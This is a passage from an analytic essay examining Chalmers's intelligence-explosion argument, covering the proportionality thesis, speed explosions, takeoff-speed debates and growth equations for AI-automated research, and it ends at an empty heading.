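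The induction has a gap at its first step. Chalmers defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent individual, but no individual builds an AI alone. A machine slightly cleverer than any single engineer might still be a worse designer than the thousands of engineers who made it. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, reports that the economist Robin Hanson raised the related point that collective achievements matter more here than the abilities of individual systems. One way to close the gap is to run many copies of the machine, so that a community of machines competes with the community of people.

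### The trend returns in "soon after"

The induction gives the number of generations but not how long each one takes. If each of the 49 generations took five years, the whole process would take 245 years, and few people would call it an explosion. For the process to finish in thirty years, each generation could take only about seven months.

The words "soon after" set the argument's timescale, and Chalmers supports them in two ways. For the step from AI to AI+, he extrapolates from "the way that computer technology always advances", since new computing products soon become obsolete. For the steps after AI+, he argues that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. This second argument is better because it compares two kinds of hardware and does not assume that a past trend will continue. But faster thinking shortens the time between generations only if the work each generation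 requires does not grow just as fast.

Chalmers needs the claim about timing. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because intelligence was already growing in other ways, such as the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the crucial matter of time. At that rate people would gain 90 points in three hundred years, which might bring them to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. His reply makes speed the difference between an intelligence explosion and ordinary improvement, but the induction doesn't establish how fast intelligence would grow.

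The objection to extrapolating from gradual trends therefore still applies to the claim that machines would far surpass people within decades, to the extent that Chalmers defends that timescale by pointing to computers' past progress. It does not affect the claim that machines could eventually do so. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals also produce ordinary exponential growth, so the trend would bend upward only if successive generations of machines brought faster progress than human designers did.

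### The proportionality thesis

The induction also assumes that greater intelligence keeps producing better designers, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its creator can design something at least 10 percent more intelligent than anything its creator could design. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes three ways it could fail.

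Intelligence might have an upper limit, although Chalmers would be surprised if evolution had stopped just short of it. Intelligence might also have little to do with design ability, so that cleverer machines would not be better designers. And returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these problems.

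If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the total is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, so even infinitely many generations would leave the machines only about 21 percent more intelligent than AI₀. If the gain stayed at 10 percent in each generation, the machines would be about 13,800 times as intelligent as AI₀ after 100 generations.

Many possibilities lie between these two. In the table, AI₀ has an intelligence of 1 and the first gain is always 10 percent.

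| Size of each later gain | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 2.6 | 13,800 | None |
| 99% of the one before | 2.5 | 460 | About 17,000 |
| 95% of the one before | 2.2 | 7.0 | About 7.0 |
| 50% of the one before | 1.2 | 1.2 | About 1.2 |

McDermott objected that increases which shrink exponentially must reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined every successor as exceeding its creator by at least δ, so shrinking gains cannot occur within the induction. He conceded that a critic can still doubt whether such successors will always be possible. In the table, machines whose gains shrink by 1 percent each time reach a limit, but they first pass 100 in generation 65, only 16 generations later than with steady gains. If the gains shrink by 5 percent each time, the machines never get much beyond 7. The two cases still look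 much alike after ten generations.

For Chalmers's argument, it is enough if the thesis holds for one type of system, which can keep producing better systems of the same type for, say, a hundred generations. He notes that the process could in principle start from a self-improving system below human level. Designers might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes a machine worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop them for long, because a design can vary in an enormous number of ways and designers can jump to a promising design that is quite different from the current one.

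### The choice of scale

All these percentages require a numerical scale of intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Suppose that four successive machines can solve 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 problems an hour. Each solves ten times as many as the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains are 100 percent, 50 percent and 33 percent. Changing the scale has turned steady gains into diminishing returns.

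Chess ratings show how this affects real evidence. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. He takes this as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But the standard rating formula is logarithmic, so each additional 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Measured by those odds, the programs improved exponentially. Thorstad's other examples, such as weather prediction, do not depend on this formula.

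The choice of scale is just as much a problem for defenders of the Singularity. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who treats intelligence as proportional to hardware must say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad reasonably asks what "intelligent" would have to mean for this to be true, and why such a gain should make computers proportionally better at designing machines.

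Chalmers would allow only scales that agree well with our ordinary judgements about intelligence. This excludes some perverse scales, but ordinary judgements mostly give only a ranking. Everyone ranks people above mice, for example, but nobody can say how many times more intelligent people are. Until someone settles on a scale, it is hard to see what would count as evidence for or against the proportionality thesis.

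Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answers them with a version of the argument that uses any self-amplifying capacity, which he calls G. A capacity is self-amplifying if having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Suppose that G is programming ability, that people are at level 100, and that they can write a program at level 110. If G is self-amplifying, that program can write one at level 121, which can write one at level 133, and so on. The argument also needs a second capacity, H, that people care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning. A high enough level of G must bring any given level of H, though H can grow more slowly than G.

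This version is easier to test, because people can check whether programs that are better at programming also write programs that are better at it. But it adds a way for the argument to fail, since programming ability might explode while other abilities lag behind. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with G than that the capacity to be happy would. The problem of scale also remains, because what counts as "proportionate" still depends on how one measures G.

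### The speed explosion

The speed explosion is a separate argument that doesn't require machines to become more intelligent. Human-level machines design faster chips and then run on them, so each design cycle is shorter than the last. In Yudkowsky's version, the cycles take 2 years, 1 year, six months and so on, adding up to 4 years.

Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), although the machines in its equations grow in number rather than speed. Solomonoff assumes that a fixed annual budget buys artificial computer scientists, so their number rises faster as computing gets cheaper. He also assumes that the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the total number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Humans alone halve the cost every four years, so a community twice as large halves it every two. Once the community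 is large, its growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its size, and the equations give it an infinite size after a finite time. If the yearly budget would buy a tenth as many artificial scientists as there are human ones at the starting price, this happens after about 11 years. With ten times the budget, it happens after 4.6 years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations break down, but still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. In the past this had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". So his causal model also relies on a historical trend, because he takes his rate of improvement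 from it.

The key assumption is clearer in an exchange on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. Hanson had argued that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to do it. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that extra intelligence was unnecessary, because "recursive Moore's Law" could outrun any task. He first stated that computer power doubles every two years, then that it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. From this he derived the infinity after four years. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the second statement needed a more detailed argument.

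Hanson was right to pick out that line, because it makes the series converge. It means that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each doubling takes w times as much thinking as the one before. The researchers also think twice as fast after each doubling, so each cycle lasts w/2 times as long as the previous one. If w is below 2, the total is

2 + 2(w/2) + 2(w/2)² + … = 4/(2 − w) years.

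This gives Yudkowsky's 4 years when w = 1, 8 years when w = 1.5, and 40 years when w = 1.9. If w is 2, every cycle lasts two years, and the speed explosion becomes ordinary Moore's law. If w is above 2, the cycles get longer and progress slows down.

Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while Moore's law continued. Spread over 21 or 22 doublings, that fall makes w about 1.14. The series still converges, to slightly less than five years, so diminishing returns of that size would not be enough to prevent a speed explosion.

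The calculation assumes, however, that all the work speeds up along with the researchers. Awret reports AI researcher Marcus Hutter's view that the outside world would seem to slow to a crawl for minds inside a speed explosion. If researchers think a thousand times faster than people, a chip factory that takes three years to build takes three thousand years of their subjective time. Such a fixed delay removes the pole, as it did in the model by Li and colleagues, although progress could still be very fast if the delay were short.

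Chalmers uses speed as a fallback in case machines turn out to be close to the limits of intelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and suggests that it would be to us as we are to dogs, if not mice. A team of the same size would have to run about 160 million times faster to do this, which is about 27 doublings in speed. The fallback doesn't rely on the proportionality thesis, but hardware would have to improve enormously.

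### What the Turing example can support

Chalmers gives little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example in 2010 compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed "a computer" and the average person designed "nothing of importance". He infers that a 10 percent gain in intelligence might well lead to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation.

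Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. An explosion requires high returns over a long series of improvements, and one early success is almost no evidence of what later ones will return. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

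Chalmers could drop intelligence and speak only of design ability, as his version with G allows. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines did not obviously have any design ability. This is his most damaging point, because each product of a self-amplifying process must be able to design the next. If Turing's computers could not design their successors, the example is not even one instance of the process. Thorstad also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, since Turing's achievement is a reason to think it was large.

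Chalmers's 2012 reply, published long before Thorstad's paper, does not address these points. He repeats that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed. But he calls the proportionality thesis the key issue, says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and regrets that none of his commentators concentrated on the thesis. His remaining argument is that the space of possible programs is vast, so evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting it. This is a good reason to doubt that there is a ceiling just above the human level, but it does not show that each generation would keep gaining as much as the last.

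Thorstad's objection removes the main evidence for the thesis but doesn't show that the thesis is false. He adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to anyone who confidently predicts AI++, which would take dozens of generations with almost undiminished gains if each improved on the last by 10 percent. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that machines will move somewhat beyond people, which would take only a few generations. Thorstad allows that diminishing productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection also doesn't affect the argument for a speed explosion.

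Later defenders have mostly argued differently. Bostrom (2014) calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it, weighted by quality, by the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence, which he calls recalcitrance. He then lists reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as quick improvements once the first brain emulation is running. Thorstad finds some of these scenarios plausible but thinks they show only that the early gains would be easy. Bostrom also relies on a historical trend. Harris explains in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom assumed roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, when in fact the effort had risen steeply.

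Other defenders concede that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad notes that Tom Davidson and David Roodman include falling research productivity in their growth models. Such models don't need the proportionality thesis, because a rapidly growing number of equally clever machine researchers may make up for harder problems.

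## Why would the break come at the human level?

Machine researchers can make progress speed up even if the machines improve at a steady rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. AI systems and people do interchangeable work, so total output is the sum of what each group produces, and AI output triples every year. To keep the table simple, people always produce 1 unit a year, and the machines catch up with them in year 0.

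| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of the total since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 150% |

Machines triple their output in year 0, just as they do every other year. Yet growth in total output climbs from 2 percent a year to 100 percent a year within four years, because people produced nearly everything at the start and machines produce most of it by the end. The date of the bend depends on how much people produce. If they produced a thousand times as much, it would come a little over six years later.

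Surpassing people therefore bends a curve if people have been doing most of the work behind it. But the total can never grow faster than 200 percent a year, the rate at which the machines were growing all along, so this bend is not an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires the machines' own growth rate to rise, and defenders of the Singularity need to explain why it would.

### When the product becomes the designer

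Proponents expect the break at the human level because human minds have done all the designing so far, and human minds change very slowly. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI could use its gains to add hardware, run faster and improve the algorithms it thinks with. Yudkowsky concludes that its growth curve should rise sharply above the human one.

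People have long used tools to make better tools, as when a toolmaker uses a good lathe to build a better one. But the toolmaker, who decides what to build, does not get any cleverer. Defenders of the Singularity argument say the human level matters because beyond it the designer improves along with the product.

The break need not come exactly at the human level. Chalmers allowed that the process could start from a system below that level, and Yudkowsky thinks an explosion needs far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses everyone at everything. He describes a possible case in which researchers already have a design capable of significant self-improvement, get excited by the early results and run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with few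 cases in between. He calls the minimum conditions for a breakthrough a great open uncertainty.

The argument is more plausible but less useful for prediction if the threshold doesn't have to be at the human level. The break might come before machines match people if the threshold is lower, and machines might overtake people without any break if it is higher. Someone who accepts this can't predict when an intelligence explosion will happen by working out when computers will match the brain.

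### Brains, culture and IQ scores

Human abilities have changed over time, and how fast depends on whether one looks at genes, accumulated knowledge or test scores.

Genes change slowest. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and Yudkowsky estimates that this growth took about five million years, or roughly one doubling every 2.5 million years. He also gives the standard formulas for how a helpful mutation spreads. If its carriers have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, the mutation has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. With an advantage of 1 percent in a population of 10,000, the mutation has about a 98 percent chance of dying out. If it does spread to everyone, that takes about 1,840 generations,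 or 46,000 years at 25 years per generation.

Knowledge accumulates much faster than genes change. People in the eleventh century would have taken much of today's technology for magic, yet only about forty generations separate them from us. Yudkowsky thinks that genetic change explains very little of the difference. Progress depends on how reliably people copy what others have learned. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, illustrates this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* while discussing experiments by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten people on average before it is lost. At 95 percent it passes through twenty.

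The average length of the chain is 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct copy. The chain is a hundred people long when p is 99 percent and a thousand when p is 99.9 percent. A species whose members became steadily better at imitation would therefore see little benefit for a long time and then a very large one, without any sudden change in their brains.

IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, which Hanson raised against Chalmers. At that rate, someone who scored an average 100 a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards. Four generations are far too few for genes to explain this, so the causes must be schooling, nutrition and other living conditions. Walsh cites the Flynn effect as a sign that minds improve slowly, and adds that raising your own IQ is about as slow and painful now as it was a hundred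 years ago. But thirty points in a century is a large rise. Hardly anyone believes that the average person of the 1920s was close to intellectually disabled, so the tests have probably measured a rise in particular skills more than in general intelligence.

Culture is a problem for the defenders because people were already improving the designers, or at least what the designers knew, long before anyone built a computer. Writing, printing, schools and laboratories all made people better at inventing things, including better ways to teach and do research. Only the brain stayed nearly the same. It is hard to tell from history how much faster progress would have been with improvable brains, because people have never had them.

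### What apes and humans can tell us about machines

Yudkowsky looks further back for an answer, to the evolution of the brain. If each improvement in intelligence made the next one harder to find, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. The fossil markers he uses put 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, and *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If the second stage had been ten times as hard as the first, it would have taken 32 million years.

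He accepts that these markers are arbitrary, and that nobody knows whether the two stages brought equal gains in intelligence. He also accepts that competition among early humans probably depended more and more on intelligence, so natural selection favoured it more strongly towards the end. But he thinks this can explain only so much. If each new mutation had brought much less benefit than the last, the formulas above imply that most would have died out and evolution would have stalled.

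Yudkowsky's second argument is about energy use. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking had been of little use to our ancestors, evolution would then have favored a smaller brain that needed less food. Instead their brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking was still worth the energy it took, and that larger brains still produced a good deal more of it.

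He then asks what would happen if a mind improved itself, instead of being improved by natural selection. Selection has no foresight and applied roughly steady pressure, yet going from apes to humans took only a brain four times as large and some better algorithms. An AI working on its own design would become better at improving it as it became more intelligent. If improvements get no harder to find, its progress should accelerate.

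Whether the break would come at the human level depends largely on why humans have achieved so much more than chimpanzees. People landed on the Moon using language, writing and a large population, none of which belongs to a single brain. If most of the gain came from crossing the threshold to language, a machine cleverer than people can't cross it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only a little way over this threshold, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another while people have to explain theirs in words. He doubts that every large gain of this kind is in the past, but admits that the growth of the brain provides very little evidence about the size of the returns.

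Paul Christiano questions a different step in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), as part of a wider case for gradual progress in AI. In the passage Ngo quotes, he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution hardly selected them for it. An individual ape gains little by passing on knowledge, even if its species would gain a great deal. Simple changes might therefore have made apes much better at science or at accumulating culture, but evolution did not select for those changes until late. In Christiano's view, the traits evolution selects for change gradually, while other traits can change very fast.

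Christiano says that AI developers train for usefulness from the start, so they would pick up the easy improvements as they went along, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. By contrast, someone who has run every day for years but never swum will improve much faster at swimming than at running once she takes lessons, because she has yet to make the easy improvements in swimming.

Christiano's reply works only if apes lacked something simple that selection could have supplied earlier. Ngo puts a 45 percent probability on this being the main reason other species lack advanced culture. He puts 40 percent on another explanation, that culture is of little use to an animal until its memory, attention and social skills are good enough for it to copy reliably. In that case, selecting for culture would not have made the rise much smoother. He gives the remaining 15 percent to the possibility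 that cultural skills are too complex for other species.

The reply also depends on developers finding the easy improvements promptly, and Ngo is only 30 percent confident of this. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers can also train systems only for what they can measure. Ngo's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text in the hope that wider skills would follow. If the abilities that matter arrive as by-products, developers are in much the same position as evolution. A commenter on Ngo's post answered that even clumsy developers can make smooth progress, as long as they keep judging each system by its usefulness.

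Christiano's argument about suddenness is stronger than Yudkowsky's. Human achievements took off quickly, but on Yudkowsky's own reading the brain improved at a fairly steady pace, so the record contains no sudden jump in intelligence that AI could repeat. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump during AI training. Christiano's reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about returns, because it concerns when the easy improvements arrive and leaves open how many there are. But that claim rests on two assumptions that fossils can't settle: that engineers face roughly the same difficulties as evolution did, and that improvements above the human level are about as easy to find as those below it.

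### Is there one human level to pass?

The argument so far treats intelligence as a quantity that apes have less of than humans and machines may have more of. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) denies that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific ranking of this kind. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Pocket calculators already beat people at arithmetic, and search engines beat them at recall. Kelly therefore thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and expects machines to have minds that are different from ours but not superior overall.

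One mind can surpass another even without a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that did better than people at every task would surpass them on any reasonable scale. Kelly doubts that anyone can build such a machine, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He compares AI to the machines of the industrial revolution, which between them outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. But those machines still changed history, and a collection of specialised programs could likewise take over AI research. Kelly was also writing before language models gave single programs a wide range of skills.

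Walsh accepts that intelligence can be compared but sees nothing special about the human level. He describes it as one stretch of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught us to distrust theories that put humans at the centre. He also asks whether machines would have to surpass an average person or the cleverest person who ever lived.

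The human level matters to the defenders' argument because people happen to be the ones designing the machines. Similarly, a rising reservoir overflows at the top of its dam, though that height is not special in the physics of water. Walsh anticipates this answer and calls it circular, because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to design a machine that can start a runaway process, which is what the defenders have to show. He is right that passing the human level does not guarantee a runaway process. He also allows that some other level might be a tipping point, which is close to Yudkowsky's own position.

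Walsh's more serious objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but human researchers, not those systems, improved deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. The objection works well against speech recognisers but has less force against a system whose task is programming or machine-learning research, since doing that task well can mean improving the algorithms on which such systems depend.

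### How long machines take to cross the human range

If the human level is a single point, machines should pass it quickly. Walsh quotes Bostrom's 2002 prediction that the period in which machines and people are roughly matched "will likely be brief". The usual argument for this is based on brain size. John von Neumann was far more productive than the average scientist, but Yudkowsky notes that he does not seem to have needed a brain even twice the average size. If such a small physical difference separates ordinary people from geniuses, a machine that matches an ordinary person should soon match a genius.

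The history of games is evidence against a sudden break at the human level. Computers took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play in chess, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI. The group published companion pages the same year on Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into categories.

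| Task | Range that machines crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman (1994) | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman (2017) | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

*Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* is by a blogger who found the argument for a quick crossing convincing until Katja Grace's data showed that chess programs had improved gradually over about fifty years. Go programs also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo made a large leap. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* describes about four decades in which chess programs beat better and better players, until they passed the world champion Garry Kasparov.

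The human range in the table is wide partly because it runs from people who barely know the rules to people who have practised all their lives. Among people with equal training, the range would be narrower, and machines would presumably cross it faster. Machines also crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, so the crossing doesn't have to take decades.

These games also don't test what would happen once machines take over the design work. Human programmers wrote the chess programs, and a program that beats Kasparov is no better at writing chess programs than one that loses to him. A defender of the Singularity argument would therefore not expect progress in chess to speed up at the human level. The games are, however, evidence against the idea that the human range is so small that machines must pass through it very quickly.

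### Uneven abilities and AI research

Machines also cross the human range at different times for different tasks. They became superhuman at draughts in 1994 and at Go in 2017, though both are board games with simple rules and a clear winner. Work that consists of many tasks has no single crossing date. *Superhuman isn't well specified* argues that "superhuman" reduces many separate abilities to a yes or no. That does no harm in chess, but an AI that replaces a remote worker needs many soft skills that are hard to teach and measure.

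Comparing machines with people can be difficult even within one task. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the best. It became a study of how people and programs differ, partly because tests often compare programs only with experts, and partly because programs and people make different kinds of mistakes. A program that rarely makes the errors people make, but makes others that no person would, is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than people.

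Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and machines overtake people at one more of them every two years. Someone who looks only at the first task will announce superhuman AI eighteen years before someone who waits for the last, though neither has measured wrongly.

A defender can reply that most of these tasks don't matter, because an intelligence explosion only needs machines that are good at AI research, even if they are hopeless at cooking or comforting a child. This is a good reply, and it fits Chalmers's version of the argument, which is framed in terms of a self-amplifying capacity. It also suggests that the break could come while machines still lag behind people in much of the economy. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an older forecast, assumes that machines will take over AI research before other mental work.

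But AI research consists of many tasks, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The same forecast estimates how long machines would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of AI research to all of it. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 10 percent chance of this taking less than a year, a 30 percent chance of it taking less than three years and a 70 percent chance of it taking less than ten. So even in AI research, the ability that matters most, the transition would probably take several years.

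Even if machines take over research gradually, most of the acceleration could come abruptly at the end, as people give up their last few tasks. Suppose machines do their share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. With machines doing 20 percent of the work, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. If the machines' share rises by ten percentage points a year, it takes seven years to get from 20 percent to a tenfold speed-up, and less than one more year to reach a hundredfold.

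## When does machine-driven research run away, and when does it fade?

When AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, two effects work against each other. Better systems supply more research effort, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Whether progress runs away or fades depends on which effect is stronger, and economics has a short equation for comparing them.

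### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's formula allows for both effects. It gives the speed of improvement as design effort, which he calls "optimization power", divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI system does its own design work, so that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount every month. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed of improvement is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic.

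Bostrom's example, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, uses falling recalcitrance. The figures that Thorstad reports from it fit a simple set-up. People working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. At the start, the system has an intelligence of 1 and contributes as much design effort as all the people together, who then carry on at the same pace. This gives

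dI/dt = a I (1 + I)

where the 1 in brackets stands for the people's effort, the I next to it stands for the machine's, and a is about 0.0385 per month. Intelligence reaches 2 after 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, just when people working alone would have finished their first doubling. With constant recalcitrance the equation would be dI/dt = a (1 + I), and intelligence at 18 months would be only 3.

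Bostrom infers that recalcitrance falls by assuming that constant effort kept Moore's law going. Each doubling then takes the same effort but adds twice as many units as the one before, so the effort per unit halves. But the effort actually rose, and we need an equation that treats effort as a separate quantity to see what follows.

### How the growth law changes when AI takes over

The economist Charles Jones published such an equation in 1995, and economists now apply it to AI research. It is called the idea production function:

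dA/dt = c A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same hardware does twice as much work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which efficiency rises. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

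Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, c E^λ / A^β. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort increases. While people do the research, E follows the size of the human workforce. The growth rate falls towards zero if that workforce stays constant, but if it grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency settles into exponential growth at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. Efficiency can therefore keep growing exponentially even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce keeps growing at a steady rate.

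When AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Measured in suitable units, E equals A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now c A^(λ−β). As efficiency rises, the growth rate increases if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and decreases if λ is smaller. So growth accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1.

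This ratio, r, is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to keep up as the problems get harder. If r is below 1, the workforce grows too little to keep up.

In the table's example, A starts at 1, c is 0.5 per year and β is 1, so r equals λ. For comparison, the second column shows a human workforce of constant size that starts with the same research effort.

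| Year | People only | AI, r = 0.8 | AI, r = 1 | AI, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 11 | 243 | 22,000 | no meaningful value |

When λ is 1.2, the equation is dA/dt = 0.5 A^1.2. This makes A^(−0.2) fall by a constant 0.1 a year, so A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−5), which goes to infinity as t approaches 10 years. When λ is 1, A grows exponentially, as e^(0.5t). When λ is 0.8, A = (1 + 0.1t)^5, which grows forever but at a falling percentage rate.

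After one year, the three AI columns differ by only about 5 percent, but their doubling times already follow different trends. With r at 1.2, the first three doublings take 1.29, 1.13 and 0.98 years. With r at 0.8, they take 1.49, 1.71 and 1.96 years. With r at 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years.

Growth models usually cap λ at 1, since a higher value means two teams achieve more than twice as much as one. The example also works within this cap. If λ is 1 and β is 5/6, r is still 1.2, and the pole moves only from year 10 to year 12.

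### Growth that fades can still be very fast

In the r = 0.8 column, progress slows from the start, as each doubling takes longer than the one before, but efficiency after 20 years is still 22 times what people would have reached on their own. Growth can therefore fail the test for a runaway, which is whether it keeps accelerating, and still produce large gains before it fades.

The example also assumes that the AI workforce is no larger than the human one it replaces. Suppose instead that a laboratory can run ten times as many AI researchers as it had people, with r still at 0.8. Efficiency then rises 11.5-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 3.4-fold in the third. Growth slows quickly, but efficiency still rises more than a thousandfold within five years. With people alone, it would have risen 3.5-fold.

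Someone living through such a surge might find it hard to distinguish from an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe a similar effect in the whole economy. Tasks that machines cannot do may eventually hold growth back, but output can rise a great deal first if machines take over many other tasks within a short time.

The value of r can also change over time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a loop strong enough to speed itself up today may weaken later, for example if data or computing power runs short. They think such a temporary acceleration would still be notable. A constant r is a simplification, so a value measured over a few years is weak evidence of how growth would proceed over many orders of magnitude.

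### Why gradual automation softens the bend

So far, we have assumed that AI takes over all the research at once. Suppose instead that people supply a fixed amount of effort H alongside the AI systems, and that each can do the other's work, so total effort is E = H + A. If AI supplies a tenth of the effort, a 1 percent rise in A raises the total by only 0.1 percent. The growth rate rises only if λ times AI's share of the effort exceeds β, which means that AI's share must exceed 1/r.

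AI has to supply more than 83 percent of the research effort if r is 1.2, more than half if r is 2, and more than a fifth if r is 5. If r is 1 or less, no share is large enough. Until AI's share passes the threshold, progress speeds up only if laboratories also hire more people or buy more hardware.

Growth speeds up gradually, even at the threshold. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, the growth rate is lowest when AI does 83 percent of the work. A further tenfold rise in efficiency brings AI's share to 98 percent. This raises the growth rate by only about 30 percent, even though the growth law has changed completely, with AI instead of human hiring now setting the pace.

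This calculation assumes that people and AI can replace each other. If some tasks still need people, more of the acceleration comes late, when AI takes over the last of those tasks.

### What it would take to reach infinity

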